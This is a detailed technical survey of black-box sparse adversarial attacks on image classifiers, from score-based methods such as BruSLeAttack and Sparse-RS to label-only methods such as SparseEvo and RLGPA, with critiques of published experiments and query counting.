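Sparse-RS does not record its failed swaps, although doing so might help an attack choose its next swap. Vo and colleagues built BruSLeAttack on this idea. Like Sparse-RS, it changes k pixels, submits one candidate per query and accepts only improvements. It differs in where the colours come from and in which pixels it removes and adds.

### One synthetic image supplies every colour

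Before the search starts, BruSLeAttack generates a synthetic image of the same size as the original, with every channel of every pixel set to 0 or 1 at random. Each pixel therefore has one corner colour for the whole attack. If the first pixel in row 8 of the synthetic image is red, the attack can turn that pixel of the cat photograph red or leave it alone, but can never make it black. In symbols, the altered image is

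$$\tilde{x} = u\,x' + (1-u)\,x,$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ is the synthetic image and $u$ is a grid with a 1 for every changed pixel and a 0 elsewhere. Only the positions in $u$ remain to be found.

Vo and colleagues write that this makes the search space eight times smaller than that of Sparse-RS. That is right for k = 1, where the cat photograph has 1,024 possible changes instead of 8,192. For larger k the reduction is much larger, because Sparse-RS can choose among eight colours for each of its k pixels. Fixing the colours therefore shrinks the space by a factor of $8^k$, which is about a billion when k is ten.

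Fixing the colours shrinks the search space, but it does not necessarily make the search easier, because it removes successful combinations along with useless ones. Suppose some pixels help the attack in only one of their eight colours. When Sparse-RS draws one of these pixels, it picks the right colour one time in eight. In BruSLeAttack, the synthetic image has the right colour at an average of one in eight of these pixels, and the others cannot help at any point in the run. On average, a randomly drawn pixel is equally likely to help in both attacks.

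In the additive model from the previous section, 50 pixels were helpful and the attack needed ten of them. If each helped in only one of the eight colours, the synthetic image would leave about six helpful pixels, and the attack would usually fail however many queries it had. If each helped in four colours, about 25 would remain and the attack could still succeed.

Fixed colours do simplify the bookkeeping. Under Sparse-RS, a pixel may be red in one query and black in another, so a useful record would need a separate entry for every pixel and colour, or 8,192 entries for the cat photograph. With one colour per pixel, the record needs only 1,024 entries, so the factor of eight is correct here. Vo and colleagues similarly argue that with more colours to track, their method might not learn quickly enough to help.

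Another test isolated the effect of the colours by giving Sparse-RS fixed colours from a synthetic image and leaving its random swaps unchanged. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with about 500 pixels and 4,000 queries, this lowered the success rate from 69.3% to 67.3%, while BruSLeAttack reached 88.6%. Across all 16 tested combinations of pixel budget and query limit, fixed colours never raised the success rate of Sparse-RS by more than 0.2 points.

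### One round of BruSLeAttack

The attack gives each pixel $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ and proceeds as follows:

1. Query ten random sets of k pixels and start from the one with the lowest loss.
2. Choose which of the changed pixels to keep, favouring those with high weights, and restore the rest to their original colours.
3. Fill the empty places with unchanged pixels, favouring those with high weights and large colour differences.
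4. Query the classifier. If the loss is lower than before, keep the new set. Otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Update the weights and repeat from step 2 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

Two counts determine a pixel's weight. The count $n_i$ goes up by one in every round in which pixel $i$ is in the old set, the proposed set or both, and it starts at 1 for the k pixels of the initial set. The count $a_i$ goes up by one whenever the attack removes pixel $i$ and the loss fails to fall. The weight is then

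$$\alpha_i = \alpha_{\text{prior}} + \frac{a_i + z}{n_i + z} - 1,$$

where $z$ = 0.01 prevents division by zero. Vo and colleagues set $\alpha_{\text{prior}}$ to 1, so the weight is simply the fraction. Among changed pixels, a high weight means that attempts to do without the pixel have often failed.

The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a list of probabilities that add up to one. The attack uses only the mean of this distribution,

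$$\theta_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j},$$

and draws the pixels to keep in proportion to $\theta_i$. In practice, this is a lottery in which pixel $i$ holds $\alpha_i$ tickets. The name "Bayesian" fits loosely, because a standard Dirichlet update adds observed counts to the prior, whereas here the added term is never positive.

For new pixels, the attack multiplies $\theta_i$ by an entry from the dissimilarity map,

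$$M_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} \left|x_{i,c} - x'_{i,c}\right|,$$

the average difference between the photograph and the synthetic image over the three channels. Take a pale patch of the cat's fur where all three channels are 0.9. A pixel there has a dissimilarity of 0.9 if its synthetic colour is black and 0.1 if it is white, so with equal weights the attack is nine times as likely to pick the black one. Vo and colleagues expect large colour changes to move the image towards the decision boundary faster.

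Here is one update with k = 3, one swap per round and equal colour differences. The attack has changed pixels A, B and C of the cat image, and the margin is 0.4. It restores C and changes D instead. The margin rises to 0.6, so the attack rejects the swap and puts C back. The counts and weights are now:

| Pixel | Removals that failed, $a$ | Rounds counted, $n$ | Weight, $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
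| A, kept throughout | 0 | 2 | 0.005 |
| B, kept throughout | 0 | 2 | 0.005 |
| C, removed and put back | 1 | 2 | 0.502 |
| D, tried and rejected | 0 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Any pixel not yet tried | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the next round, the attack uses these weights to choose which two of A, B and C to keep. It would drop C about once in 5,000 rounds, compared with one round in three under Sparse-RS, so it will almost certainly replace A or B. When it draws the new pixel, it is about a hundred times less likely to pick D than a pixel it has never tried, whereas Sparse-RS would be as likely to pick D as any other unchanged pixel.

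Suppose the attack now replaces B with an untried pixel E, and the margin falls to 0.2, so it accepts the swap. The weight of C drops from 0.50 to 0.34 because $n$ increased in a round that did not test C. A has a weight of 0.003 and E has 0.010, so A is now the pixel most likely to be replaced.

One failed swap is weak evidence, though. The margin may have risen because D made the picture look more like a cat, while C had no effect. The problem is worse with large sets. In targeted ImageNet attacks with 500 pixels, the first round swaps about 50 at once. If the loss rises, the attack credits all 50 removed pixels and lowers the weight of all 50 new ones to 0.01, including any that would have helped on their own. Later rounds can correct some of these errors, but the attack rarely retries a rejected pixel while untried pixels remain.

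Anyone who implements the attack from the paper should watch for two apparent slips. The displayed formula for $a_i$ counts pixels added in failed swaps, whereas the text and the pseudocode count removed ones, as described here. The share of pixels to swap in round $t$ is printed as

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0\left(t^{m_1} + m_2^{\,t}\right),$$

with $m_1$ = 0.24 and $m_2$ = 0.997. This grows from about twice $\lambda_0$ in the first round to about nine times $\lambda_0$ in round 10,000, although the text describes swaps that shrink. A minus sign in front of $m_1$ would produce the intended fall.

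### Targeted attacks on ImageNet

The main comparison with Sparse-RS used targeted attacks. Vo and colleagues picked 200 correctly classified ImageNet images from 200 classes and five random target classes for each image, which gave 1,000 attacks per network. The sparsity levels of 0.4% and 1.0% correspond to about 200 and 500 pixels. The table shows BruSLeAttack's success rate after different numbers of queries, and the figures in brackets are its lead over Sparse-RS in percentage points.

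| Network and sparsity | 4,000 queries | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 0.4% | 57.3% (+7.4) | 69.4% (+3.9) | 77.3% (+3.2) | 82.7% (+3.6) |
| ResNet-50, 1.0% | 88.6% (+19.3) | 94.2% (+12.1) | 96.8% (+7.0) | 97.7% (+3.4) |
| ViT-B/16, 0.4% | 26.0% (+4.5) | 37.3% (+5.5) | 43.9% (+4.3) | 49.0% (+3.8) |
| ViT-B/16, 1.0% | 56.8% (+13.7) | 72.4% (+16.3) | 81.3% (+15.7) | 86.8% (+12.5) |

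Vo and colleagues report a lead of roughly ten points at 1.0% sparsity. On the ResNet-50, that figure is an average over leads that vary widely with the query budget. The lead is 19 points at 4,000 queries but only 3 at 10,000, because by then both attacks succeed on nearly every image. On the ViT, which is harder to attack, the lead stays between 12 and 16 points. With 200 pixels, it is only three to seven points on either network.

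The same figures can also be compared by query count. With 500 pixels on the ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack does about as well after 4,000 queries as Sparse-RS does after 8,000. With 200 pixels, it needs roughly 8,700 queries to match what Sparse-RS achieves with 10,000.

Part of BruSLeAttack's early lead may come from a difference in the two attacks' schedules. Sparse-RS shrinks its swaps over the whole query budget, while BruSLeAttack's formula depends only on the round number. If Vo and colleagues took all four Sparse-RS figures from a single run with a limit of 10,000 queries, its swaps at query 4,000 were larger than they would have been in a run with a limit of 4,000. This problem doesn't affect the comparison at 10,000 queries, where the lead is below four points in three of the four rows.

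BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS is also small on easier tasks. In targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a limit of ten pixels, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 42.3% of 9,000 pairs of image and target class after 100 queries, against 36.2% for Sparse-RS. After 500 queries, the rates were 68.2% and 66.3%. Vo and colleagues also ran about 60,000 attacks on STL-10, a set of 96-by-96 images. With a limit of 50 pixels, BruSLeAttack's success rate was 83.3% after 1,000 queries, against 78.7% for Sparse-RS, and 94.1% against 91.6% after 4,000. These samples are large enough to show that the advantage is real.

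In untargeted attacks on the ImageNet ViT with 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS nearly disappears. The success rates are 46.7% and 46.4% with 20 pixels, and 92.6% and 92.2% with 100. The lead is larger on the ResNet-50 with 20 pixels, but the paper gives two different values for BruSLeAttack's result. One table lists a success rate of 72.4%, which leaves 27.6% of images correctly classified, and another lists the remaining accuracy as 24.0%. Sparse-RS leaves 33.6% correctly classified in both tables, so the lead is either 6.0 or 9.6 points. That 3.6-point difference is as large as some of the leads in the targeted tests.

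The only evidence that BruSLeAttack beats Sparse-RS comes from experiments by BruSLeAttack's designers. *Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026) calls BruSLeAttack the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks, but uses it to compare defences rather than attacks. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also runs BruSLeAttack, but compares it with the paper's own method, not with Sparse-RS.

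### Which part of the attack does the work

Since fixed colours did not improve Sparse-RS, BruSLeAttack's advantage must come from the weights, the dissimilarity map, the size of the swaps or a combination of these. Vo and colleagues tested the map by switching it off in targeted ImageNet attacks on 500 pairs of image and target class. With a limit of 100 pixels and 4,000 queries, Sparse-RS succeeded on 20.6% of pairs, BruSLeAttack without the map on 19.6% and the full attack on 23.6%. The whole lead in this setting therefore came from the map, which favours large colour changes and is not learned from queries.

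With 300 pixels and 4,000 queries, Sparse-RS reached 57.6%, BruSLeAttack without the map 71.6% and the full attack 75.6%, so most of the 18-point lead no longer comes from the map. The weights are the obvious candidate, because a larger set contains more useless pixels to identify and replace. But no run in the paper keeps BruSLeAttack's swap sizes while giving every pixel the same weight, so the experiments do not separate the effect of learning from that of a better choice of swap size. An evaluator with the code could easily run that test.

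The source of the replacement colours has a large effect on BruSLeAttack's success rate. The next table gives the rates for targeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 500 queries.

| Source of the colours | 10 pixels | 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random corner colours, as in BruSLeAttack | 68.2% | 98.5% |
| Colours drawn from the photograph's negative | 70.2% | 97.9% |
| A photograph of the target class | 62.7% | 97.2% |
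| Two random colours per pixel, chosen by the search | 60.1% | 91.2% |
| Four random colours per pixel, chosen by the search | 57.9% | 95.3% |
| Channel values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 55.5% | 96.3% |
| Channel values clustered around mid-grey | 41.5% | 91.9% |

Extreme colours matter most when the attack can change only a few pixels. Switching from corner colours to colours near mid-grey loses 27 points with ten pixels and seven points with 40 pixels. Colours from the photograph's negative, which differ more from the original, do slightly better than random corners with ten pixels and slightly worse with 40.

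The search was less successful when it could choose from two or four colours for each pixel, which Vo and colleagues attribute to the larger search space. That cannot be the full explanation, because four colours did better than two with 40 pixels. A wider choice of colours might help after several thousand queries, when the search has used up the best pixels in its synthetic image, but this experiment stopped at 500.

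The choice of synthetic image barely affects the overall success rate. Vo and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten random seeds, each with new synthetic images, and the success rate with ten pixels stayed between 68.1% and 68.7%. This is an average over 9,000 attacks, so an attack on a particular image could still fail with one synthetic image and succeed with another. Restarting with a new synthetic image could therefore be worthwhile for an evaluator who wants the lowest robust accuracy.

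Fixed colours limit BruSLeAttack when it can change very few pixels. With k = 1 on CIFAR-10, there are only 1,024 possible changes, so a run of 1,000 queries tests nearly all of them if it seldom repeats a pixel. Further queries could add little without a new synthetic image. In an untargeted test in this setting, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 27.9% of images, compared with 19.5% for the one-pixel attack. With five pixels, the rates were 86.4% and 62.3%.

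### Copying pixels from the image itself

*Pixle* (Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) copies pixels from a small patch of the image to random positions elsewhere in it, so it doesn't need to choose colours. It makes up to 50 attempts and keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the correct class. It then repeats this cycle from the improved image, up to 100 times. A second version accepts each improvement as soon as it finds it, as Sparse-RS does, which may save queries but can leave the search stuck.

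Pixle keeps no record of individual pixels. It shows that an attack does not need extreme colours if it may change enough pixels. Against two CIFAR-10 networks, it succeeded on all 1,000 test images, averaging 119 and 80 queries. On TinyImageNet, which has larger images and more classes, its success rates were 99.6% and 100%. The one-pixel attack, which Pomponi and colleagues allowed to change five pixels, succeeded on 64.7% and 84.5% of CIFAR-10 images, with about 5,100 queries per image.

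That comparison gives Pixle a large advantage, because it has no fixed pixel budget and changes more pixels each time a cycle improves the image. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it changed 26.8 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 22.8. A limit of ten would turn many of its successes into failures. To compare Pixle fairly with BruSLeAttack, an evaluator would need to stop each run once it had changed more than k pixels and count it as a failure.

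### Taking the order from another model

GreedyPixel, the attack by Wang and colleagues, computes the gradient of a substitute model's margin for the image and ranks all pixels by the size of their gradients. It then works down the list, trying all eight combinations of raising or lowering the three channels at each pixel, which takes eight queries to the target model. It keeps the best combination if that lowers the target's margin and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged.

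When the size of a change is unlimited, the eight combinations are the eight corner colours. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image therefore takes 8,192 queries, as many as the exhaustive first phase of CornerSearch. Unlike CornerSearch, GreedyPixel keeps each useful change as it goes, so it usually succeeds long before the end of the pass. The eight queries for a pixel do not depend on one another, so a computer can run them in parallel.

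Wang and colleagues state that after one full pass, no single-pixel change can lower the loss further. This holds if each pixel's effect is independent of the others. In a real network, a change late in the pass can make an earlier choice wrong, so the claim is guaranteed only after a pass in which the attack changes nothing.

They compared GreedyPixel with BruSLeAttack at a limit of 20,000 queries. Only BruSLeAttack had a fixed pixel budget. The last column below is GreedyPixel's mean number of queries divided by eight. This estimates how many pixels it tried, which is an upper limit on how many it changed.

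| Network | BruSLeAttack: success; mean queries | Pixel budget | GreedyPixel: success; mean queries | Pixels tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.7%; 367 | 10 | 100%; 318 | about 40 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.0%; 913 | 50 | 99.9%; 980 | about 120 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 98.6%; 1,509 | 50 | 100%; 1,620 | about 200 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 99.3%; 391 | 50 | 99.9%; 477 | about 60 |

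GreedyPixel's higher success rates are weak evidence that its search is better, because it could change more pixels on the difficult images. It also needed more queries on the three ImageNet networks, but its changes were less conspicuous. Thirty people judged 20 of 50 ImageNet pictures altered by GreedyPixel indistinguishable from the originals, compared with two of 50 altered by BruSLeAttack. Wang and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates, which tend to direct changes to edges and textures, where they are harder to see than on a plain background.

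Ranking with a surrogate saves few queries. Wang and colleagues tested this with changes of at most 4/255 per channel, which is not a sparse attack but uses the same procedure. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate's ranking reduced the mean number of queries from 2,220 with a random order to 1,997. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the success rate within 20,000 queries was 54.9% with a random order, 57.6–60.0% with three different surrogates and 86.1% when the ranking came from the target model itself. A good order clearly helps, but the surrogates' gradients provided only a small part of the benefit. The query count also leaves out the computation needed for these gradients.

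### Searching for several goals, or training a policy

In *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Williams and Li (2023) argue that attacks limited only by a pixel budget often make changes that are easy to spot. Their attack, SA-MOO, tries to minimise both the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes. Zhou and colleagues group it with Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack as methods that need scores.

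With several goals, there may be no single best candidate. Suppose one altered cat image changes five pixels from black to white, and another changes 12 pixels slightly. Each is better by one measure. Multi-objective methods usually discard a candidate only if another is at least as good by every measure and better by one, so they would keep both images. This gives the evaluator a choice of trade-offs, but it also uses queries to make the changes smaller. Those queries don't help if the evaluator only wants to know whether any change of k pixels fools the model. SA-MOO's success rate with small changes also belongs to a stricter threat model than Sparse-RS's success rate.

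*Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Attacks* (Song, Ko and Jung, 2024) uses reinforcement learning in an attack called RFPAR. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* describes RFPAR as relying on REINFORCE, a standard method that samples actions from a probability distribution and makes those that earned high rewards more likely. BruSLeAttack also turns past results into probabilities, but by counting failed removals rather than training a model.

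*Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* argues that scattered pixels suit adversarial attacks better than the patches that earlier query-based methods often used, so RFPAR changes scattered pixels. The Sparse-RS results for scattered pixels and patches support this. RFPAR also works on object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one picture, and on images of up to 1,920 by 1,200 pixels. Song and Jung (2025) report that it removed objects from YOLOv8's detections on Argoverse, a set of driving scenes. A 2026 extension attacks models that label every pixel of an image, using only predicted labels, not scores.

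## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack both need the scores to tell a good swap from a bad one. A label-only attacker sees the same label, such as "cat", after either kind of swap until the search happens to succeed.

Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and restore original pixels for as long as the label stays wrong. Each query tests whether certain changes are still needed to keep the image misclassified, and either answer is useful. The attack has a working adversarial example throughout, and the search only reduces the number of changed pixels.

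A targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class. If the target is "dog", this is a dog photograph, which differs from the cat photograph in nearly all 1,024 pixels. An untargeted attack can start from the cat photograph and add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the classifier makes a mistake. That usually leaves far fewer pixels to restore.

### Pointwise: restore greedily

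Suppose noise has changed five pixels of the cat photograph, and the classifier now predicts "dog". Suppose also that each change lowers the margin by a fixed amount: 0.7 for pixel A, 0.4 for B, 0.5 for C, 0.2 for D and 0 for E. Together, the changes lower the margin from 1.0 to −0.8. The attacker restores one pixel per query and sees the label but not the margin.

| Query | Pixel restored | Hidden margin | Label | What the attack does |
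|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | −0.4 | dog | keeps B restored |
| 2 | C | 0.1 | cat | changes C back |
| 3 | D | −0.2 | dog | keeps D restored |
| 4 | E | −0.2 | dog | keeps E restored |
| 5 | A | 0.5 | cat | changes A back |

Two changed pixels remain, A and C. A second pass confirms that the attack can restore neither, so it stops after seven queries.

A different order would have left more pixels changed. If the attack restores A first, the margin is −0.1 and the label is still "dog", so the attack keeps that restoration. B, C and D must then all stay changed, which leaves three changed pixels. The attacker can't foresee this, because the label is "dog" whether the margin is −0.1 or −0.8. In the final image, restoring any single changed pixel would change the label, but a much smaller set of changes may have been possible.

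This is the Pointwise attack, which Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* for small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They ran it ten times per image to reduce the effect of an unlucky pixel order. The median number of changed pixels was 9 on an ordinary network, 22 on their own ABS classifier and 36.5 on their Binary ABS classifier. Later Sparse-RS results on both ABS classifiers suggest that much of this apparent robustness came from a weak search.

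*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) used Pointwise to evaluate a classifier that gradient attacks cannot handle directly because the underlying network's output is discrete. *Foolbox* (2017), a Python library of attacks, contains the reference implementation of Pointwise.

Pointwise makes slow progress on colour images because it restores only one channel value per query. An ImageNet image has 150,528 of these values, so 20,000 queries can restore at most 13% of them. A pixel counts as restored only when all three of its channels are restored. Even if every restoration worked, only about 0.2% of pixels would be restored, and the sparsity would still be about 0.998. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, measured a median sparsity of 0.9975 in targeted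 attacks.

They also tried restoring several values per query. The table gives the mean sparsity over 100 pairs of ImageNet pictures (lower is better), with their own attack, SparseEvo, in the last row.

| Attack | 2,000 queries | 8,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, 1 value per query | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pointwise, 8 values | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Pointwise, 32 values | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
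| Pointwise, 128 values | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| SparseEvo | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Large groups make fast progress at first and then stall, so no fixed group size suits the whole run. If the attack needs 5% of the values that are still changed, a random group of eight has a 66% chance of containing none of them, while a random group of 128 has only about a 1 in 700 chance.

### SparseEvo: evolve a mask

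SparseEvo restores whole pixels. It describes a candidate by a mask, a grid of ones and zeros in which 1 marks a pixel that keeps its colour from the starting image and 0 marks a restored pixel. The same researchers later used a similar mask in BruSLeAttack.

SparseEvo keeps a population of ten masks. To build it, the attack restores a random 0.4% of the pixels for each mask and tries again if the label is no longer wrong. The printed algorithm starts counting towards its query limit only after this stage, which takes at least ten queries. Each round then works as follows:

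1. Pick two masks at random, excluding the best one, and cross them by taking each pixel's entry from one or the other with equal probability.
2. Take the best mask and also restore every pixel that the crossed mask restores.
3. Restore a small random share of the pixels that are still changed.
4. Query the classifier. If the label is still wrong and the image is closer to the original than the worst mask's image, replace the worst mask.

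"Closer" means a smaller $\ell_2$ distance, and an image with the wrong outcome counts as infinitely far away. Suppose the best mask has restored pixel A, one random mask has restored B, and the other has restored C. The new mask always restores A and has a one in four chance of restoring both B and C. One query then tests a combination of restorations that have each worked separately.

If the code follows the printed algorithm, this sharing soon stops. Every new mask starts from the best one and only restores more pixels, so any that succeeds becomes the new best. After about ten successes, the original masks are gone, and each mask in the population has restored every pixel that its predecessors restored. Crossing two older masks then adds nothing to the best one, so all further progress comes from step 3. This makes SparseEvo close to Pointwise with whole pixels and a group size that shrinks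 as fewer changed pixels remain. In targeted ImageNet attacks, step 3 tries restoring 0.1% of the changed pixels at a time, which is about 50 pixels at the start and five once 5,000 remain. The shrinking group size probably explains much of SparseEvo's lead over the fixed groups in the table.

SparseEvo's lead over Pointwise is smaller when both attacks start from noise. In untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median fraction of pixels changed after 2,000 queries was 0.0008 for SparseEvo and 0.0016 for Pointwise, or about 40 and 80 pixels. Vo and colleagues also adapted HopSkipJump, a label-only attack designed for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits, by keeping only some of its changed pixels after each step. Each new step disturbs the whole image again, so on CIFAR-10 the adapted attack still changed 94% of pixels after 20,000 targeted queries, compared with 2.5% for SparseEvo.

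### RLGPA: learn how much to restore

RLGPA, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, also restores groups of changed channel values and keeps each restoration if the label stays wrong. A learned planner sets the size of the groups and the order in which they are tested. The standard group is 0.2% of the channel values that are still changed, and the planner can double or halve that. When every channel value in an ImageNet image is changed, the three possible sizes are 603, 302 and 151 values. When 1,000 changed values remain, the sizes are 4, 2 and 1.

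The attack can order its tests in three ways. "Primary" starts with the smallest changes. "Safe" forms random groups and starts with those whose changes are largest on average. "Memory" ranks groups by how often earlier restorations of their values succeeded. A successful restoration permanently removes a value from the search, so in practice Memory starts with the values whose restorations have failed least often. Zhou and colleagues combine the orderings and group sizes into seven actions. Each action tests up to 32 groups, using one query per group, and the attack then regroups the values that are still changed.

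The planner is a small neural network that estimates the future reward from each action. Its input is 56 numbers about the state of the search, such as the share of values still changed, the queries left and the recent success of each action. It receives no information about the image. It is rewarded for restoring values, with larger rewards late in the run, and its training carries over from one image to the next.

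Zhou and colleagues tested 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images in each mode. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced the sparsity to the limit within its query budget.

| Network and goal | Sparsity limit | Queries | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.05 | 1,000 | 90.0% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.01 | 2,000 | 25% | 61% |
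| ResNet-50, ImageNet, targeted | 0.005 | 20,000 | 29.0% | 75.5% |
| ViT, ImageNet, targeted | 0.005 | 20,000 | 15.5% | 73.0% |
| ViT, ImageNet, untargeted | 0.005 | 2,000 | 74.0% | 51.5% |
| ViT, ImageNet, untargeted | 0.005 | 5,000 | 93.0% | 98.0% |

RLGPA does better with full budgets and strict limits. SparseEvo does better in the untargeted ViT case at 2,000 queries and, by a much wider margin, in the CIFAR-10 case at 1,000. These gaps are too large for the sample sizes to explain.

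A bigger problem is that RLGPA counts and restores single channel values, while SparseEvo always changes whole pixels. In the targeted CIFAR-10 test, RLGPA's median sparsity after 2,000 queries was 0.0085, or 26 values, which could be spread over 9 to 26 pixels. SparseEvo's median of 0.0181 is about 19 pixels. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, RLGPA's median of about 510 values could cover 170 to 510 pixels, and SparseEvo's median was about 350 pixels. The published figures therefore don't show which attack is better under a pixel budget. Anyone with the code could find out by counting the changed pixels in RLGPA's final images.

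The baseline results also need checking. SparseEvo did worse in the untargeted reruns than in its own paper, with a CIFAR-10 median of 0.0215 after 500 queries instead of 0.0049, but slightly better in the targeted reruns. Pointwise reached 0.656 after 20,000 targeted ImageNet queries. At one value per query, it could hardly have got below 0.87, so Zhou and colleagues must have run a different version or counted something differently.

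### Does the planner learn anything useful?

Zhou and colleagues ran an unusually full set of controls, all on targeted CIFAR-10 attacks. In the clearest test of learning, they trained the planner on some images, froze it, and attacked 20 others. The median number of changed values was 165 with no training and 23 after training on 40 images. The share of test images below a sparsity of 0.01 rose from 20% to 60%. That is only eight more images, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the results improved on all 20.

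That shows an improvement over an untrained network, which can be a very poor planner. The next comparison used 100 images, the same starting points and 2,000 queries.

| How the attack chooses its actions | Success at 0.01 | Median changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Trained planner | 59% | 24.5 |
| Always Memory with the standard group size | 57% | 25.5 |
| Fixed schedule | 50% | 30.5 |
| Planner with its input removed | 44% | 44.5 |
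| Planner with training switched off | 21% | 122.5 |

The planner was not significantly better than the best single action (p = 0.85). Choosing actions at random gave 46%, significantly worse than the planner. Learning the group size did not help significantly either. But the attack needs to regroup the remaining values as it goes, because the median rose to 128 with fixed groups.

Memory probably succeeds because it moves on from changes it has failed to restore. When few values remain, Primary sorts them the same way each time and can spend query after query retrying the same 32 small changes. An evaluator might therefore drop the planner and always use Memory, at least on CIFAR-10. That would also avoid having to decide how to account for learning carried from image to image. Zhou and colleagues report no such comparison for ImageNet, where the search is longer and a planner could help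 more.

### Reading a sparsity curve

For a score-based attack with a fixed k, an evaluator can record the query at which each image is first misclassified. A label-only attack starts from an image that is already misclassified, so it is more useful to record how many pixels are still changed after each query. The usual plot shows the median of this count against the number of queries, with quartiles to show how much it varies across images.

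We can measure success at every pixel budget k from one such run. Suppose a run on the cat photograph has 300 changed pixels after 500 queries, 60 after 1,000 and 9 after 2,000. With k = 100, it succeeded between 500 and 1,000 queries, and with k = 10, between 1,000 and 2,000. With k = 5, it failed within its budget of 2,000 queries. Sparse-RS would need a separate run for each k.

Comparing models at a single query budget can mislead. Vo and colleagues used SparseEvo for targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images with a sparsity limit of 0.02. After 10,000 queries, the ResNet-50 had withstood 66.8% of the attacks and the ViT 20%, which makes the ViT look much weaker, but after 20,000 queries the figures were 2.2% and 2.4%.

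Curves from label-only and score-based attacks do not belong in one ranking, even when both axes match. A targeted label-only query reveals only whether the classifier still predicts the target, which is one bit, while a score query on CIFAR-10 returns ten numbers. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) gives this difference as the reason label-only attacks need more queries. Zhou and colleagues leave score-based attacks out of their query comparisons for the same reason. Targeted label-only attacks also start from a picture that the classifier already assigns to the target class, and Sparse-RS does not need one.

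In the BruSLeAttack paper, Vo and colleagues plot their attack after 10,000 score queries beside SparseEvo and Pointwise after 20,000 label queries. BruSLeAttack wins easily, which they say is expected. The plot gives little evidence about which search is better designed, because the attacks had different information to work with. Such a comparison can still help someone who runs a classifier estimate how much protection comes from hiding the scores. Both attacks would need the same model, images, target classes and pixel budget, and the result would describe the effect of access to the scores.

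## Counting the queries an attack uses

In the published descriptions of sparse attacks, a limit of 10,000 queries can allow 10,001, 10,009 or 11,000 classifications by the target model. The totals differ because only some papers count initial samples, success checks and other submissions. The differences disappear under a strict definition of a query, which counts every image the target model classifies, whatever the reason for submitting it.

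The counter is safest in the function that passes images to the model, rather than in the attack's own loop. For each original image, this function counts the images it passes on, stops at N, and records the count at the first success. Eight versions of the cat photograph submitted together add eight to the count, while looking up a stored answer adds nothing because the model receives no image.

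A counter in that position also records unnecessary calls. BruSLeAttack's pseudocode computes the loss and the predicted class on consecutive lines, each with a separate call to the classifier on the same image. A program that copied those lines literally would use two queries per round, although both values can be computed from the output of one.

### Where the printed counters start

Sparse-RS uses one query to score its random starting image, then sets its counter to 0. The loop makes one query per step while the counter is below N, so a failed run uses N + 1 queries. If the starting image fools the classifier, the printed count is 0 even though the attack has used one query.

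BruSLeAttack scores ten random sets of pixels and starts from the best. Its counter, t, starts at 1 after this step, and the loop runs while t is below the limit T. A failed run therefore uses T − 1 queries in the loop and T + 9 in total. The appendix confirms the ten initial samples, but Vo and colleagues do not say whether their reported query counts include them, so an evaluator should check the code before relying on results at small budgets.

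Both attacks stay strictly within their query limits if the Sparse-RS counter starts at 1 and the BruSLeAttack counter starts at 10. Their swap schedules then need a separate round number that keeps its original starting value.

Nine extra queries could matter in a run of 100, though they hardly matter in a run of 10,000. In the targeted CIFAR-10 test with ten pixels, BruSLeAttack's success rate was 42.3% after 100 queries and 54.7% after 200. It rose by an average of 0.42 points per query over the first hundred and 0.12 over the second. If the curve flattens steadily, nine more queries near the 100 mark would add between 1.1 and 3.8 points. BruSLeAttack led Sparse-RS by 6.1 points there, so uncounted samples could explain only part of the lead. At 500 queries, they would explain at most about 0.3 points of a two-point lead.

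### Starting images, batches and success checks

A targeted label-only attack starts from a photograph that the model assigns to the target class. Checking each candidate photograph takes one query, including those the model assigns to another class. Zhou and colleagues count the query that confirms the starting photograph in RLGPA's budget, so the attack has used one query before it restores anything. SparseEvo's printed query count excludes its starting stage. Untargeted attacks that start by adding noise in stages until the model makes a mistake also use a query at each stage.

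Evaluators also submit each unaltered image once to check whether the model classifies it correctly. They usually leave this query out of N, which is reasonable if they do so for every attack and report the omission, since it would add only one query per image.

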